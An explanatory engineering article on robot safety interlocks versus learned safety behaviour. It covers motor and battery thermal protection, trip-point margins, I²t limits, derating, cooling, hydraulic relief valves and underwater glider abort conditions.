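# Fixed safety interlocks and learned safety behaviour in robots

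## What an interlock is and what learned safety behaviour is

A safety interlock is a fixed rule, built into a machine's hardware or software, that forces or blocks an action when a measurement meets a set condition. Engineers fit robots with interlocks so that a motor loses power before it burns out, a heater comes on before a battery freezes, or an arm stops before it hits someone. Learned safety behaviour is a tendency to avoid harm or damage. A robot's controller acquires it in training, and no explicit rule enforces it. Trained neural networks now control many robots, and they can learn to keep away from a limit long before any interlock has to act.

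A robot can have both a fixed interlock and learned safety behaviour. The Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot of about 16 kg, has an interlock that shuts it down when any of its twelve motors reaches about 86 °C. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) put 5 kg on a Go2's back and walked it at 1 m/s under a learned controller trained without regard to motor temperature. It shut down after 19 minutes. They also trained a controller to walk in a way that heats the motors less, on straighter legs. With the same load, the robot walked for 174 minutes, until the battery was empty. Its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the shutdown temperature, so the interlock did not trigger.

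### Sensor, trip point and safe state

A sensor turns a physical quantity into a signal. On the Go2, that quantity is motor temperature. The trip point is the sensor value at which the interlock acts, here about 86 °C. The safe state is the condition the interlock puts the machine in, here a robot that has stopped walking.

An interlock doesn't need a computer. The protector described in Oriental Motor's *AC Motor Overheat Protection Device* uses a bimetal strip, made of two bonded metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as it warms. The switch opens at 130 ± 5 °C and closes again at 85 ± 20 °C. The strip serves as the sensor, sets the trip point and acts as the switch.

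Industries use the word "interlock" differently. HSE's *Control systems*, undated guidance for chemical plants from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes trips from interlocks. A trip detects that a measurement has passed a set point and takes the plant to a safe state, while an interlock stops an operator or a controller from giving a command that could start a hazard. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the basic international standard for machine design, defines an interlock even more narrowly, as a device that keeps hazardous machine functions from operating under set conditions, generally as long as a guard is open. All of these, including trips, are fixed rules that force or block an action, and the broad sense of "interlock" covers them all.

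A machine with a spinning blade under a hinged cover shows both forcing and blocking. In the example from IEC (2004), the International Electrotechnical Commission's basic guide, lifting the cover by 5 mm cuts the motor's power and applies a brake, and the blade stops within one second. Under the ISO definition of an interlocking guard, the blade cannot run again until someone closes the cover, and closing it does not by itself start the machine.

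Choosing a robot's safe state takes more thought than choosing its trip point. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) defines the safe state as the state of the equipment when safety is achieved, and notes that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. For a fan, turning the power off is enough. A legged robot stays up only while its motors push against the ground, so cutting their power on a staircase because one is overheating would make the robot fall. Some safe states may even require more power. A cold battery may need its heater on, which protects it only while there is energy left to run the heater.

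### Control loops, alarms and guards

An ordinary control loop also measures and acts. It repeatedly compares a measurement with a desired value and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does to keep a battery at a suitable temperature. HSE distinguishes process control, which keeps a plant within its normal operating limits, from protection, which acts when the plant is about to leave its safe limits. In a risk assessment, a failed control loop counts among the causes of an accident and gets no credit as a defence. Nobody may claim that a control loop fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, which is about eleven years of continuous running.

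The wiring does not always show whether a device is there for routine control or for protection, because the same device can do both. MoonRanger, a solar-powered rover for the polar regions of the Moon, faces surface temperatures that vary by 250 degrees, and its batteries accept charge only above 0 °C and must stay below 35 °C. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Active Thermal Management*, the heaters are normally run by Schmitt triggers, simple circuits that switch on at one temperature and off at another, usually without any computing. Together they form a control loop. If a component's temperature still drifts past those thresholds, software overrides the circuit and commands the heater directly. If that fails, the software switches on the heaters of neighbouring components, and as a last resort it stops the rover and turns its solar panel to the sun to charge and warm up.

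Because the same heater serves the control loop and the first stage of protection, both fail if its element burns out. To prevent this kind of shared failure, HSE asks for protective systems that are sufficiently independent of the control system. MoonRanger's later stages are more independent, since neither a neighbouring heater nor the sun depends on the broken part. The IEC guide allows a control system to carry out safety functions, but the system then counts as safety-related, and the more its designers rely on it, the more rigorously they must engineer it.

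An alarm alerts a person to a condition but leaves them to act, so its reliability depends largely on that person. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about one time in ten. Exceptional care over training, instructions and alarm design may reduce that to one in a hundred at best. An alarm is also useless when nobody can respond to it, as during the long periods when MoonRanger has to work without contact with Earth.

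ISO defines a guard as a physical barrier designed as part of the machine. The cover over the blade is a guard, and the interlock consists of the switch that senses the cover's position, its circuit and the brake. A cover that is bolted shut needs no sensor, and it cannot react too late because its protection does not depend on reacting. The IEC guide makes the same distinction for heat. A sensor in a motor's windings that cuts the power before they overheat is an example of functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. Insulation that can withstand high temperatures may protect against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to inputs.

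### Protecting the machine and protecting people

The Go2's thermal shutdown responds to the temperature of its motors, not to whether a bystander is in danger. Standards differ on whether damage to a machine is a safety issue. ISO defines harm as physical injury or damage to health and excludes property damage from its scope. The IEC standard of the same year includes damage to property and the environment. The older IEC guide defines safety by injury to people, including injury caused indirectly by property damage, but says engineers can use the same methods for systems that only protect equipment.

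Motor protection and protection of people differ more in their evidence than in their definitions. An engineer can test motor protection by deliberately and repeatedly overheating the motor. Ségas and colleagues tested their thermal model of the Go2 on 21 recorded runs, ten of which ended in thermal shutdown. Designers can't injure people to test a safeguard, so they have to argue from hazard analysis, component failure rates and accident records. ISO warns against presuming that a risk is low because the accident record is short or empty. Months of walking without overheating provide some evidence about a robot's motors but little about what happens when a child runs in front of it.

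A rule that protects the motor can endanger a person next to it. Oriental Motor's bimetal switch closes automatically once it has cooled, and if the supply is still on, the motor can restart while someone has a hand in the mechanism. ISO lists the return of power after an interruption among the causes of unexpected start-up, a hazard it defines by the risk to persons. HSE also advises against trips that reset themselves unless the designer can justify them.

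### Policy, reward and training in simulation

A policy is the function that turns a robot's sensor readings into commands. In a learned controller it is usually a neural network, a long calculation with many adjustable numbers that are set by training. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, trained such a policy for the Unitree A1, another four-legged robot. The network runs fifty times a second. Its inputs include the speed the operator has commanded, the tilt and rotation of the body, the position, speed and temperature of each of the twelve motors, and the previous command. It outputs a target position for every joint, which a conventional controller at the joint converts into motor current.

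The designers write a reward, a formula that scores what the robot is doing at each moment, rather than specifying how the legs should move. Qian and colleagues award up to 1 point for moving at the commanded speed, by the formula exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the error in metres per second. A perfect match earns the full point, and an error of half a metre per second earns about 0.37. Other terms subtract points for tilting or for jerky commands, and a trial that ends early, as it typically would after a fall, incurs a penalty of 200. Another term subtracts points when a motor close to a 60 °C limit heats up too fast. The terms are added together, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another.

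Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error to collect as much of this reward as possible. The training program runs the policy with some randomness in its commands, scores what happens, and adjusts the network so that commands that led to a higher total reward than expected become more likely. In symbols, it searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive moments and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

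Trial and error can damage a robot, so most of it takes place in simulation. Qian and colleagues ran 8,192 simulated robots in parallel, in 20-second trials, for 6,000 rounds of learning. They varied the payload from 0 to 4 kg, the motor strength by up to 20 per cent either way, and the ground friction, so that the policy would not depend on one exact robot. They also modelled how heat builds up in each motor and flows to its neighbours. Without such a model, which an ordinary walking simulator doesn't need, the simulated motors never get hot, and a policy could learn to avoid heat only by accident.

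### Untaught, trained to avoid, and checked

Three arrangements are easy to confuse, because any of them can give a robot that does not overheat.

An untaught policy is trained without reference to the limit. One example is the controller that lasted 19 minutes on the Go2. Ségas and colleagues did include penalties for power use and uneven loading of the joints in its reward, and both are rough stand-ins for heat, but these penalties were far from enough with 5 kg on the robot's back. An untaught policy can appear thermally safe as long as the work is light. Qian and colleagues point out that the A1's motors rarely reach the overheating threshold without a payload or a lasting outside force.

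Learned safety behaviour, in the strict sense, comes from penalising a policy during training for approaching a limit. The policy does not need to be able to sense that limit. The A1 policy receives motor temperatures as input and can change its gait as they rise. The Go2 policy that walked for 174 minutes has no temperature input. During its training, a thermal model predicted how hot each motor would eventually become if the robot kept up its current gait, and the reward penalised the hottest of those predictions. The policy learned a cooler way of walking, which the robot uses whether its motors are cold or close to shutdown. If a motor ran hot for a reason that the other sensors did not detect, this policy could not respond.

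In *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a walking policy, then a second policy that adjusts the walking commands according to the heat of the motors. The second policy looks more like a check, but it was also trained with reward. No one specified a temperature at which it must act or how much it must reduce the load, so it is still learned safety behaviour.

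A checked policy sends its commands through a separate rule that an engineer wrote. The simplest rule is a torque cap, which limits the motor to a set torque whatever the network commands. Safety filters are more refined and change a command only when it would break a stated limit. A torque cap holds even if the network has learned nothing about heat. But it can also cause damage, because reducing torque can endanger a robot's balance. Ségas and colleagues observe that engineers have mostly used torque caps and similar model-based limits on fixed or slow-moving machines, where this risk does not arise.

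The arrangements can also be combined. The Go2's shutdown sits beneath both the policy trained to manage heat and the one that wasn't, and an engineer could add a torque cap to either. If a log shows that the motors stayed cool, an engineer can't tell from it which of these safeguards was responsible. To find out, someone has to read the reward and trace what lies between the network and the motors, or replace the network's output with a very large command on a test stand. A torque cap will still limit that command, but the learned caution will be gone because it was only a property of the commands the network produced.

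## Designing temperature protection: heating, cooling and shutdown

### What heat and cold damage

Designers of thermal protection start with the part that fails first. In an electric motor, that is usually the insulation, a thin coating that keeps neighbouring turns of copper wire from touching. Manufacturers classify insulation by its maximum temperature, such as 130 °C for class B and 155 °C for class F. Above that temperature the insulation breaks down, according to *Motor overload protection (i²t) and standstill protection*, a guide from Synapticon, which makes the electronics that feed current to motors.

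Other parts may need a lower limit. Permanent magnets can lose strength for good if they get too hot. Grease thins in the heat and stiffens in the cold. *Design and Characterization of 3D Printed, Open-Source Actuators for Legged Locomotion* (Urs, Adu and colleagues, 2022) describes motor and gearbox units for a robot's legs, built largely from plastic. The team limited the windings to 100 °C and printed the parts nearest the motor in a heat-resistant resin because ordinary printing plastic would soften there.

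Cold does its worst damage to lithium-ion batteries while they charge. During charging, lithium ions move into the spaces between the layers of a graphite electrode. Cold slows the ions, and those that cannot enter the graphite in time settle on its surface as lithium metal, which is called plating. *Low-Temperature Electrolytes for Lithium-Ion Batteries* attributes this to a narrow voltage margin. Graphite takes up lithium at only 0.01 to 0.25 V above the voltage at which the metal can form, and the slow movement of ions in the cold uses up that margin.

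*Mechanistic Understanding of Lithium-Ion Adsorption, Intercalation, and Plating* describes how the metal can grow into dendrites, branching deposits that may short-circuit the cell and lead to thermal runaway, in which heat drives reactions that release more heat. Even without a short circuit, the battery loses capacity. In *Study on low-temperature cycle failure mechanism of a ternary lithium ion battery*, a commercial 25 Ah cell permanently lost some capacity after repeated charging and discharging at −10 °C because part of its lithium had become inactive metal.

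Many designers block charging below 0 °C, as MoonRanger's do, but the temperature at which lithium plating begins varies. *A review of improvements on electric vehicle battery* lists the cell's design, its age and the charging rate among the factors that affect it. Some researchers have found plating at just below 25 °C, and fast charging can cause it in warmer cells too. A 0 °C limit is therefore safe only for particular cells and charging currents. Designers can set the limit higher to add a margin, or reduce the charging current as the battery gets colder.

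### The one-node thermal model

To see how quickly a motor approaches its limit, engineers often treat it as a single lump with one temperature. Qian and colleagues start from this one-node model for the motors of the Unitree A1:

C dT/dt = I²R − (T − T_ambient)/R_th

The left side is the heat that stays in the motor. C is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the motor by one degree, and dT/dt is the rate at which its temperature T rises. On the right, I²R is the heat the current I produces in windings with electrical resistance R. The last term is the heat that escapes to the surroundings. The thermal resistance R_th is how many degrees hotter than its surroundings the motor must be to shed one watt.

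A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, so the heat grows with the square of the torque. Ségas and colleagues measured 0.494 W of heat per (N m)² for the hip and thigh motors of the Go2. A torque of 5 N m therefore produces 12 W of heat, 10 N m produces 49 W and 20 N m produces 198 W. When torque varies, its average understates the heat. A motor that spends half its time at 20 N m and half at zero averages 10 N m, but it produces twice the heat of a motor that holds 10 N m steadily.

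A motor also produces more heat as it gets hotter, because copper's resistance rises by about 0.39 per cent per degree. Producing the same torque generates 24 per cent more heat at 86 °C than at 25 °C. Kollmorgen's *Managing PM AC Servo Motor Overloads* (2025) warns that a motor running above its continuous current rating can go into thermal runaway unless something cuts the power in time.

If the load stays constant and light enough, the motor eventually sheds heat as fast as it produces it. Setting dT/dt to zero gives the highest rate at which the motor can produce heat indefinitely, (T_max − T_ambient)/R_th. *RAIPAL* (2026) calculated the continuous limit of each joint in a humanoid arm this way, after driving the joints with constant current in a 20 °C room. A robot then moved two 5 kg discs, one in each arm, for 25 minutes through the worst poses for each joint.

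When a Go2 is standing still, a thigh or calf motor loses about 0.18 W for each degree it is warmer than the surrounding air. At the shutdown temperature of 86 °C, it could lose 10.8 W in air at 26 °C but only 8.3 W in air at 40 °C. The hotter air cuts the torque the motor can sustain by about 12 per cent, so a torque limit set in a cool laboratory may be too high in summer.

The product R_th × C is the motor's time constant, the time it takes to complete about 63 per cent of the change to its final temperature. For the Go2 motor in still air, this is about 39 minutes. A robot can therefore exceed its continuous limit for several minutes before any motor gets too hot, so a short test may not reveal the overheating.

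### From a damage limit to a trip point

The trip point has to be lower than the damage limit, because the sensor may be wrong, its reading arrives late, and the motor keeps warming until the protection takes effect. If the motor warms at a steady rate, the highest acceptable trip point is:

trip point = damage limit − sensor error − heating rate × (sensor lag + time to act)

Ségas and colleagues found a heat capacity of 421 J/K and a sensor lag of 12.2 seconds on the Go2. Suppose a motor generates 60 W more heat than it sheds, which takes a steady torque of roughly 11 N m. Its temperature rises by 60/421, or about 0.14 °C, per second, and the sensor reading trails the real temperature by 0.14 × 12.2, or about 1.7 °C.

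The remaining values are assumptions for this example. If damage begins at 95 °C, the sensor may read 2 °C too low, and the robot needs 5 seconds to lie down and cut the power, the motor warms by another 0.7 °C in that time. The three allowances total 4.4 °C, so the trip point must be near 90 °C or lower.

This result depends strongly on the heating rate. At 200 W of net heating, the motor warms by 0.48 °C a second, and the same calculation gives a trip point just below 85 °C. A trip point of 90 °C would then be too late, and so would the Go2's actual 86 °C if the assumed damage limit were correct. Designers have to base the trip point on the fastest heating the robot can produce. Capping the current reduces that heating, so they should calculate the cap and the trip point together.

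With a larger margin, the robot stops while its motors could still work safely. *The importance of thermal protection for torque motors* describes designers who keep a motor well below its maximum temperature because the sensor's output is delayed, or who buy a more powerful motor than the job needs. In a legged robot, a larger motor also adds weight for the legs to carry.

For a cold limit, by contrast, the heater has to switch on above the temperature at which damage begins. The margin has to cover the sensor error and any further cooling before the heat reaches the coldest cell.

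### When the winding is hotter than the sensor

The 421 J/K in the Go2 calculation is the heat capacity of the motor's body, where the sensor reading comes from. The copper winding is much lighter and can be much hotter. Machine Design's *Why servomotor temperature sensors can give misleading readings* gives measurements and calculations for a 60 mm diameter motor. At its rated continuous load in 25 °C air, the winding settles at 130 °C and the case at 100 °C.

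At four times the rated torque, which produces sixteen times the heat, the same winding goes from 25 °C to 130 °C in 25 seconds. By then the case has reached only 30 °C. After another 70 seconds the winding approaches 280 °C, while the case is at about 40 °C. An interlock with its sensor on the case would not have acted. The one-node model also fails, because it predicts 62 °C for the winding after the first 25 seconds.

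A two-node model gives the winding and the housing separate temperatures. Kawaharazuka, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation and Control of Motor Core Temperature with Online Learning*, used one on a humanoid whose motors pull on wires that serve as muscles:

C₁ dT₁/dt = I²R − (T₁ − T₂)/R₁

C₂ dT₂/dt = (T₁ − T₂)/R₁ − (T₂ − T_ambient)/R₂

T₁ is the winding temperature and T₂ is the housing temperature. In one of their motors, the winding has a heat capacity C₁ of 2.10 J/K and the housing has a heat capacity C₂ of 29.0 J/K. The thermal resistance R₁ between them is 1.20 °C per watt, so the winding temperature responds to a change in current with a time constant of only 2.5 seconds.

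With these values, a pull of 200 N produces about 12 W of heat and makes the winding about 14 °C hotter than the housing. At 300 N, the largest pull the robot allows, the difference is 32 °C. To keep the winding below 80 °C at every load, a fixed trip point on the housing would have to be at 48 °C or lower. This would often cause spurious trips during light work, when the winding is barely warmer than the housing and there is no danger.

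Kawaharazuka and colleagues' method instead estimates the winding temperature fifty times a second from the pull and the housing temperature. A second calculation, covering the next 30 seconds, sets the largest pull that will bring the winding to 80 °C. This lets the robot pull hard for a short time, whereas the two-node model gives a continuous limit of about 120 N at an ambient temperature of 30 °C. However, the calculation penalises temperatures both above and below 80 °C, so 80 °C is a target, not a strict ceiling. A designer who needs a ceiling would still want a separate trip point above 80 °C.

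The model also has to match the individual motor. After 90 seconds under the same 200 N pull, the housing temperatures of a new motor and one used for more than half a year differed by about 15 °C. Kawaharazuka and colleagues therefore adjust the model's five thermal parameters while the robot runs, by comparing predicted and measured housing temperatures. A large change in the parameters can also reveal a failing motor.

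Putting the sensor on the winding instead does not always solve the problem. According to Machine Design, a temperature switch in a small motor may fit only on the end turns, where the wire loops out of the motor's core, and these are not always the hottest part. In some motors it doesn't fit on the winding at all. When a robot holds a pose, a stationary motor can carry more current in one of its three sets of windings than in the others, so a single sensor may be on a cooler set.

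Urs and colleagues measured the temperature of a motor's winding from its electrical resistance. To calibrate the method, they heated the motor in front of a thermal camera and found that the resistance rose by 0.51 per cent per degree. They could then work out the winding's average temperature even inside a closed housing, although an average can miss a hot spot.

### I²t protection

Many motor drives protect the winding without a temperature sensor by using a method called I²t, which estimates heating from the square of the current and how long it flows. The motor maker maxon builds this method into its controllers. An engineer enters the nominal current, which the motor can carry continuously, and the thermal time constant of the winding, both from the motor's data sheet. One of maxon's controllers updates its estimate of the heat in the winding every 40 microseconds.

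The one-node model shows how long an overload can last. If a winding starts at the temperature of its surroundings and carries n times its nominal current, it reaches its limit after a time of

t = τ ln(n²/(n² − 1))

where τ is the winding's time constant and ln is the natural logarithm. For twice the nominal current, the result is 0.29 τ, and for four times it is 0.06 τ. maxon gives 0.3 and 0.1. For a winding with a time constant of 2.5 seconds, like the one in the wire-driven humanoid, double current is available for about three quarters of a second.

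When the I²t estimate reaches the limit, maxon's controllers cut the current back to the nominal value and leave the motor on, so a leg keeps some of its strength. A simpler timer, which allows a fixed overload for a fixed period, would have to be short enough for the largest current and would cut off smaller overloads too early. I²t also accounts for heat left over from earlier bursts.

The method cannot detect heat that does not come from the current. SEW-Eurodrive's *Thermal motor protection without temperature sensor* lists poor cooling and a hotter environment among the influences the method misses, and warns that an overload at low speed may still damage the winding. Legged robots spend much of their time in that state, producing high torque with little movement. A drive that loses its temperature estimate when switched off and on will also treat a hot motor as cold.

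I²t and a temperature sensor on the housing work well together, because I²t uses current to detect fast heating in the winding, while the sensor detects slow heating from any cause.

### Hysteresis

A heater that switches on and off at the same temperature will chatter. If a battery heater switches on below 6 °C and off above 6 °C, then near 6 °C, electrical noise of a tenth of a degree in the sensor signal is enough to switch it several times a second, which can wear out a relay. The remedy is hysteresis, a gap between the temperatures that switch the protection on and off.

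According to DJI, the battery heating system in its Mavic 2 Enterprise drone starts when the battery falls below 6 °C and then keeps it between 6 and 8 °C. Suppose a battery needs 300 J to warm by one degree, loses 10 W to the cold air and has a 20 W heater. It would warm from 6 to 8 °C in one minute and cool back to 6 °C in another, so the heater would switch on every two minutes. A wider gap between the temperatures at which the heater switches on and off means less switching but larger swings in temperature.

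Robots often need several temperature thresholds for one battery, because charging and flying have different temperature requirements. The drone retailer heliguy's *Does DJI Matrice 400 battery support self-heating functionality?* describes a charging station that heats a battery if it is below 5 °C and starts charging only once it is above 20 °C. On another DJI drone, the Matrice 3D, heating begins below 18 °C and an interlock blocks take-off below 10 °C, according to heliguy's *How does the DJI Matrice 3D Series Intelligent Flight Battery's self-heating function*. The heater stops after take-off, when the battery's own current warms it. Mars robots also use thresholds to control their heaters, but a heater that runs too long there can drain the battery it protects.

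The gap between a motor's shutdown and restart temperatures also determines how long the robot stands idle. If a Go2 motor stopped at 86 °C and could restart at 70 °C, it would need about 12 minutes to cool in a 26 °C room, losing heat only to still air. With a two-degree gap, it could restart in a little over a minute, but it would overheat again almost at once under the same load.

### Warning, derating and stopping

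Stopping is often a robot's most disruptive response, so designers set milder responses to trigger first. The following scheme uses assumed values for a motor with a trip point of 90 °C.

| Motor temperature | Response | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | Warn the operator | Below 67 °C |
| 75 °C | Start the fan | Below 70 °C |
| 80 to 90 °C | Derate: reduce the permitted torque gradually from full to zero | Torque returns gradually as the motor cools |
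| 90 °C | Lie down and cut motor power | Below 70 °C, and only after a person restarts the robot |

Derating reduces heating quickly because a motor's heat output rises roughly with the square of its torque. At 85 °C in this scheme, the motor may use half its maximum torque, which produces about a quarter of the heat. Derating doesn't need hysteresis, since a small change in temperature causes only a small change in the torque limit.

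Derating can still make a robot fall. If the scheme's maximum torque is 20 N m and the motor has the thermal properties of a standing Go2's, the temperature settles at about 88 °C, where the motor is allowed only about 4 N m. A wheeled robot would slow down, but a legged robot that needs 6 N m at the knee to stand would sink to the ground without ever reaching the trip point that starts the controlled descent. The designer has to check whether derating can reduce the allowed torque below what the robot needs to stay upright and, if so, make the descent start before that happens.

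Reducing speed is often safer than limiting torque, because the controller keeps the full strength of the legs for balance. Ségas and colleagues mention an earlier team that had to slow its robot during summer trials to keep the front-leg motors from overheating. Slowing down does not help much if a heavy load is causing the overheating, because the robot needs torque to hold the load up even when standing still.

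Engineers also derate batteries. In the cold, a battery's management system reduces the charging power it accepts. *A review of improvements on electric vehicle battery* reports that this can lower the conversion efficiency of 50 kW car chargers from as much as 93 per cent at 25 °C to 39 per cent at −25 °C.

### Motors that heat each other

In the one-node model, heat escapes only from the motor to the air. In a compact leg, heat also flows between motors. Qian and colleagues add a term for each neighbouring motor, (T_i − T_j)/R_ij, which is the temperature difference divided by the thermal resistance between the two motors.

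On the Go2, the calf motor sits beside the thigh motor. Ségas and colleagues found that 0.335 W of heat flows between them for each degree of temperature difference, almost twice what either motor loses to still air per degree. If the calf motor stays at 80 °C in a 26 °C room, an idle thigh motor will settle at about 65 °C, counting only these two heat paths and its small standby power. A torque limit set for a thigh motor alone on a test bench would then be much too high.

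A motor's cooling also depends on its position on the body. At a walking speed of 1 m/s, moving air increases heat loss by about half in a front-leg motor but only about a third in a rear-leg motor, because the rear legs move in the wake of the front ones. Each motor therefore needs its own temperature check, since the average over all twelve could look safe while one overheats.

Heat also continues to move between motors after a stop. An idle motor can keep warming for some time if its neighbour is hotter, so a system that switches off only the hottest joint should keep monitoring the ones next to it.

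### Fans and liquid cooling

Cooling lowers the thermal resistance between the motor and the air, which raises the torque that the motor can sustain. Urs and colleagues put two small fans on each of their plastic actuators to blow air over the windings, and the thermal resistance fell by a factor of about 3.5. Since heat grows with the square of the current, the continuous current rose by the square root of that factor, so it nearly doubled.

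The motor's own rotation could not drive the cooling fan, because a leg motor often has to hold a load without turning. A fan on its shaft would then stop just when the robot needed cooling. A robot with twelve of these actuators therefore carries 24 separate fans.

Fans help much less during short bursts, because most of the heat stays in the copper regardless of airflow. In Urs and colleagues' thermal model, the actuator reaches its temperature limit after 20 seconds at 9.2 A or 2 seconds at 22 A. A robot that overheats during a long walk therefore needs better cooling, but overheating during a jump calls for a heavier winding or a lower current cap.

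Liquid can carry far more heat than air. On 19 April 2026 a humanoid called Lightning, made by the Chinese phone company Honor, ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record of about 57 minutes. Scientific American (2026) reports that Honor adapted the motors' liquid cooling from its smartphones. According to a *China Daily* description in New Atlas' *Robot smashes human record in half-marathon* (2026), fine channels run deep into the motors, and a pump moves more than four litres a minute. AMDT Lab's *Development of Integrated Liquid Cooling Joint Actuators for Humaniod Robot Applications* names Tiangong, from a Beijing robotics centre, among the competitors that used similar technology.

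A coolant removes heat at a rate equal to its mass flow times its specific heat capacity times its temperature rise. If the coolant behaves like water, four litres a minute carry away about 280 W while warming by one degree. That is more than the 244 W the whole Go2 drew while walking with a 5 kg load under the policy under which it overheated. At that flow, getting heat from the copper into the channels and from the radiator into the air is harder than carrying it in the liquid. Channels inside the motor shorten the path from the copper to the coolant.

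The pump and radiator also use power. In *Localized Thermal Management of Induction-Heated Microrobots for Hyperthermia Applications* (2026), a laboratory rig cools a heating coil with a 4 W pump, rated at five litres a minute, and a 1.8 W fan. Together they would add about 4 per cent to the 142 W that the Go2 needed with the same load and a cooler gait. A robot's pump may need considerably more power than this one, because narrow channels resist the flow.

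The weight that liquid cooling adds may be a bigger drawback than the need for a pump. A robot that becomes 5 per cent heavier needs about 5 per cent more torque to stand in the same posture, and its motors then produce about 10 per cent more heat. Kawaharazuka and colleagues chose to limit their humanoid's motors in software partly because extra cooling hardware was hard to fit into a body with human weight and proportions. Ségas and colleagues similarly looked for alternatives to liquid cooling because it adds mass, power draw and expense.

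A cooling system can also fail. With its fans running, the actuator of Urs and colleagues can shed 33 W continuously in 25 °C air while its winding stays at 100 °C. If the fans stop and the load does not change, the winding warms by roughly 10 °C in the first minute, towards a final temperature of more than 250 °C. I²t protection would not react, because the current is still at the value the engineer entered as safe. A robot that relies on fans or a pump therefore needs a temperature sensor in addition to I²t protection, and preferably a check on the fan speed or coolant flow, so that it can reduce the load before the motor gets hot.

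## Designing pressure and load protection

Temperature protection usually has seconds or minutes to act. Pressure and mechanical load can pass a safe limit within a few thousandths of a second, before many sensors and computers can respond. Engineers therefore rely more on parts that give way by themselves, such as valves and clutches, and on limiting in advance how hard a robot can push and how fast it can move.

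### Relief valves and pressure switches

Hydraulic robots move their joints by pumping oil into cylinders, and pneumatic robots use compressed air. If the pump keeps running while a joint is blocked, the pressure rises until a hose or seal fails. The usual protection is a relief valve, in which a spring presses a plug against an opening in the pressure line. The valve opens when the oil pushes harder than the spring:

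opening pressure = spring force / area of the opening

With a spring force of 420 N and an opening of 20 mm², the trip point is 21 N/mm², or 210 bar. Above that pressure, oil flows back to the tank. The valve needs no computer, sensor or electricity, because the oil moves the plug.

The pressure still climbs a little above the 210 bar trip point, because the plug has to compress the spring further to let more oil through. If the spring gains 50 N of force per millimetre and the plug must lift by half a millimetre to pass the pump's full flow, the pressure reaches about 222 bar, and the weakest hose has to withstand that pressure.

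An open relief valve also turns the pump's work into heat. At 210 bar and ten litres a minute, that is 3.5 kW, which soon overheats the oil. Designers therefore add a pressure switch that acts earlier. It might stop the pump at 190 bar and let it restart at 160 bar, a hysteresis of 30 bar. If the switch's wiring fails or the motor doesn't stop, the relief valve still limits the pressure. But dirt can jam the valve, and a mechanic can tighten its spring too far, so someone has to test its opening pressure from time to time.

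A relief valve protects only the part of the circuit to which it is connected. When a control valve closes to hold a leg still, it traps oil in the cylinder and cuts that oil off from the relief valve at the pump. If the robot then lands from a jump and the leg pushes on a 2 cm² piston with a force of 6 kN, the trapped oil reaches 300 bar, even though the pump line never exceeds 210 bar. A second relief valve at the cylinder limits this pressure by letting the leg fold a little.

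### Pressure that remains after power-off

Many hydraulic robots carry an accumulator, a vessel in which compressed gas keeps a reserve of oil under pressure. It lets the robot use oil faster than the pump can deliver it during a jump, and it stays charged when the pump stops. One litre of gas at 200 bar releases about 14 kJ if it expands slowly to 100 bar, enough energy to lift a 70 kg robot 20 metres. Even with the main switch off, a valve that shifts can still move an arm, and a mechanic who loosens a fitting can release a jet of oil.

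One way to release stored pressure is to use a dump valve that an electromagnet holds shut. If power is lost, a spring opens the valve and the accumulator drains into the tank. Since this could also drop a raised arm, designers may fit another valve at the cylinder to trap oil there and hold the load. That trapped oil needs its own gauge and bleed screw.

In a pneumatic robot, the air in every hose and cylinder stores energy, because air compresses far more than oil. A valve that vents the system on power loss releases most of this energy. When the supply comes back, a slow-start valve refills the cylinders gradually, so a limb doesn't jerk into position.

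### Underwater vehicles: depth, leaks and drop weights

The dangerous pressure on an underwater robot comes from the surrounding water and increases by about one bar for every ten metres of depth. No valve can relieve it, so the vehicle has to ascend to reduce it. Its usual safe state is therefore floating at the surface, where its radio also works.

The Slocum glider is a small torpedo-shaped vehicle that sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy. Its manual, from Teledyne Webb Research, gives these abort conditions, among others. The first three are settings from a sample mission, and the leak threshold is the glider's default:

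| Condition | Trip point |
|---|---|
| Too deep | 1,000 m, checked every 10 seconds |
| Stuck at one depth | 120 seconds |
| No sign of life from the control computer | 7,000 seconds |
| Leak | Sensor voltage below 2 V (normally 2.5 V) |

The leak sensor is a circuit whose voltage drops when moisture short-circuits it. The depth check needs a margin for delay, just as a motor's temperature trip does. In the ten seconds between checks, a glider that sinks at 0.1 m/s goes one metre deeper. Autosub6000, a propeller-driven British research vehicle that descends at 0.9 m/s, would go nine metres deeper.

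The Slocum glider aborts a mission differently depending on what still works. Normally its software abandons the mission, makes the glider buoyant and switches on its radios and locating devices. If the software itself may be faulty, the glider uses only the low-level programs that run the individual devices. As a last resort, a separate timer circuit drops a 470 g lead weight if the computer has not reset the timer for 2 or 16 hours, depending on a setting on the circuit board. The weight hangs on a metal link, which an electric current corrodes in about 15 minutes in salt water and four hours in fresh water.

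The link needs current, so the Slocum carries a backup battery for it. Other vehicles hold the weight with an electromagnet, which releases it when power is lost. That design works with a dead battery, but a loose connector can also drop the weight and end a mission unnecessarily.

A glider does not have to drop its weight at every abort. In a log from Rutgers (2025), a glider aborted because of a software error but kept its weight. It was shallower than its working depth, which was set at 206 m, with an at-risk depth of 221 m and a crush depth of 225 m. In another log from Rutgers (2022), a glider aborted because of a leak in the forward compartment, and the program started to burn the link holding the weight.

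In *Underwater Glider Reliability and Implications for Survey Design*, Brito, Smeed and Griffiths (2014) collected the records of 12 European laboratories. Of 163 Slocum missions, 44 ended early for technical reasons and three ended with the loss of the glider. Across all the gliders, leaks ended 15 missions early, more than any other cause, and 14 of those missions used Slocums. The figures include missions that operators cut short, so they do not show how often the automatic abort worked.

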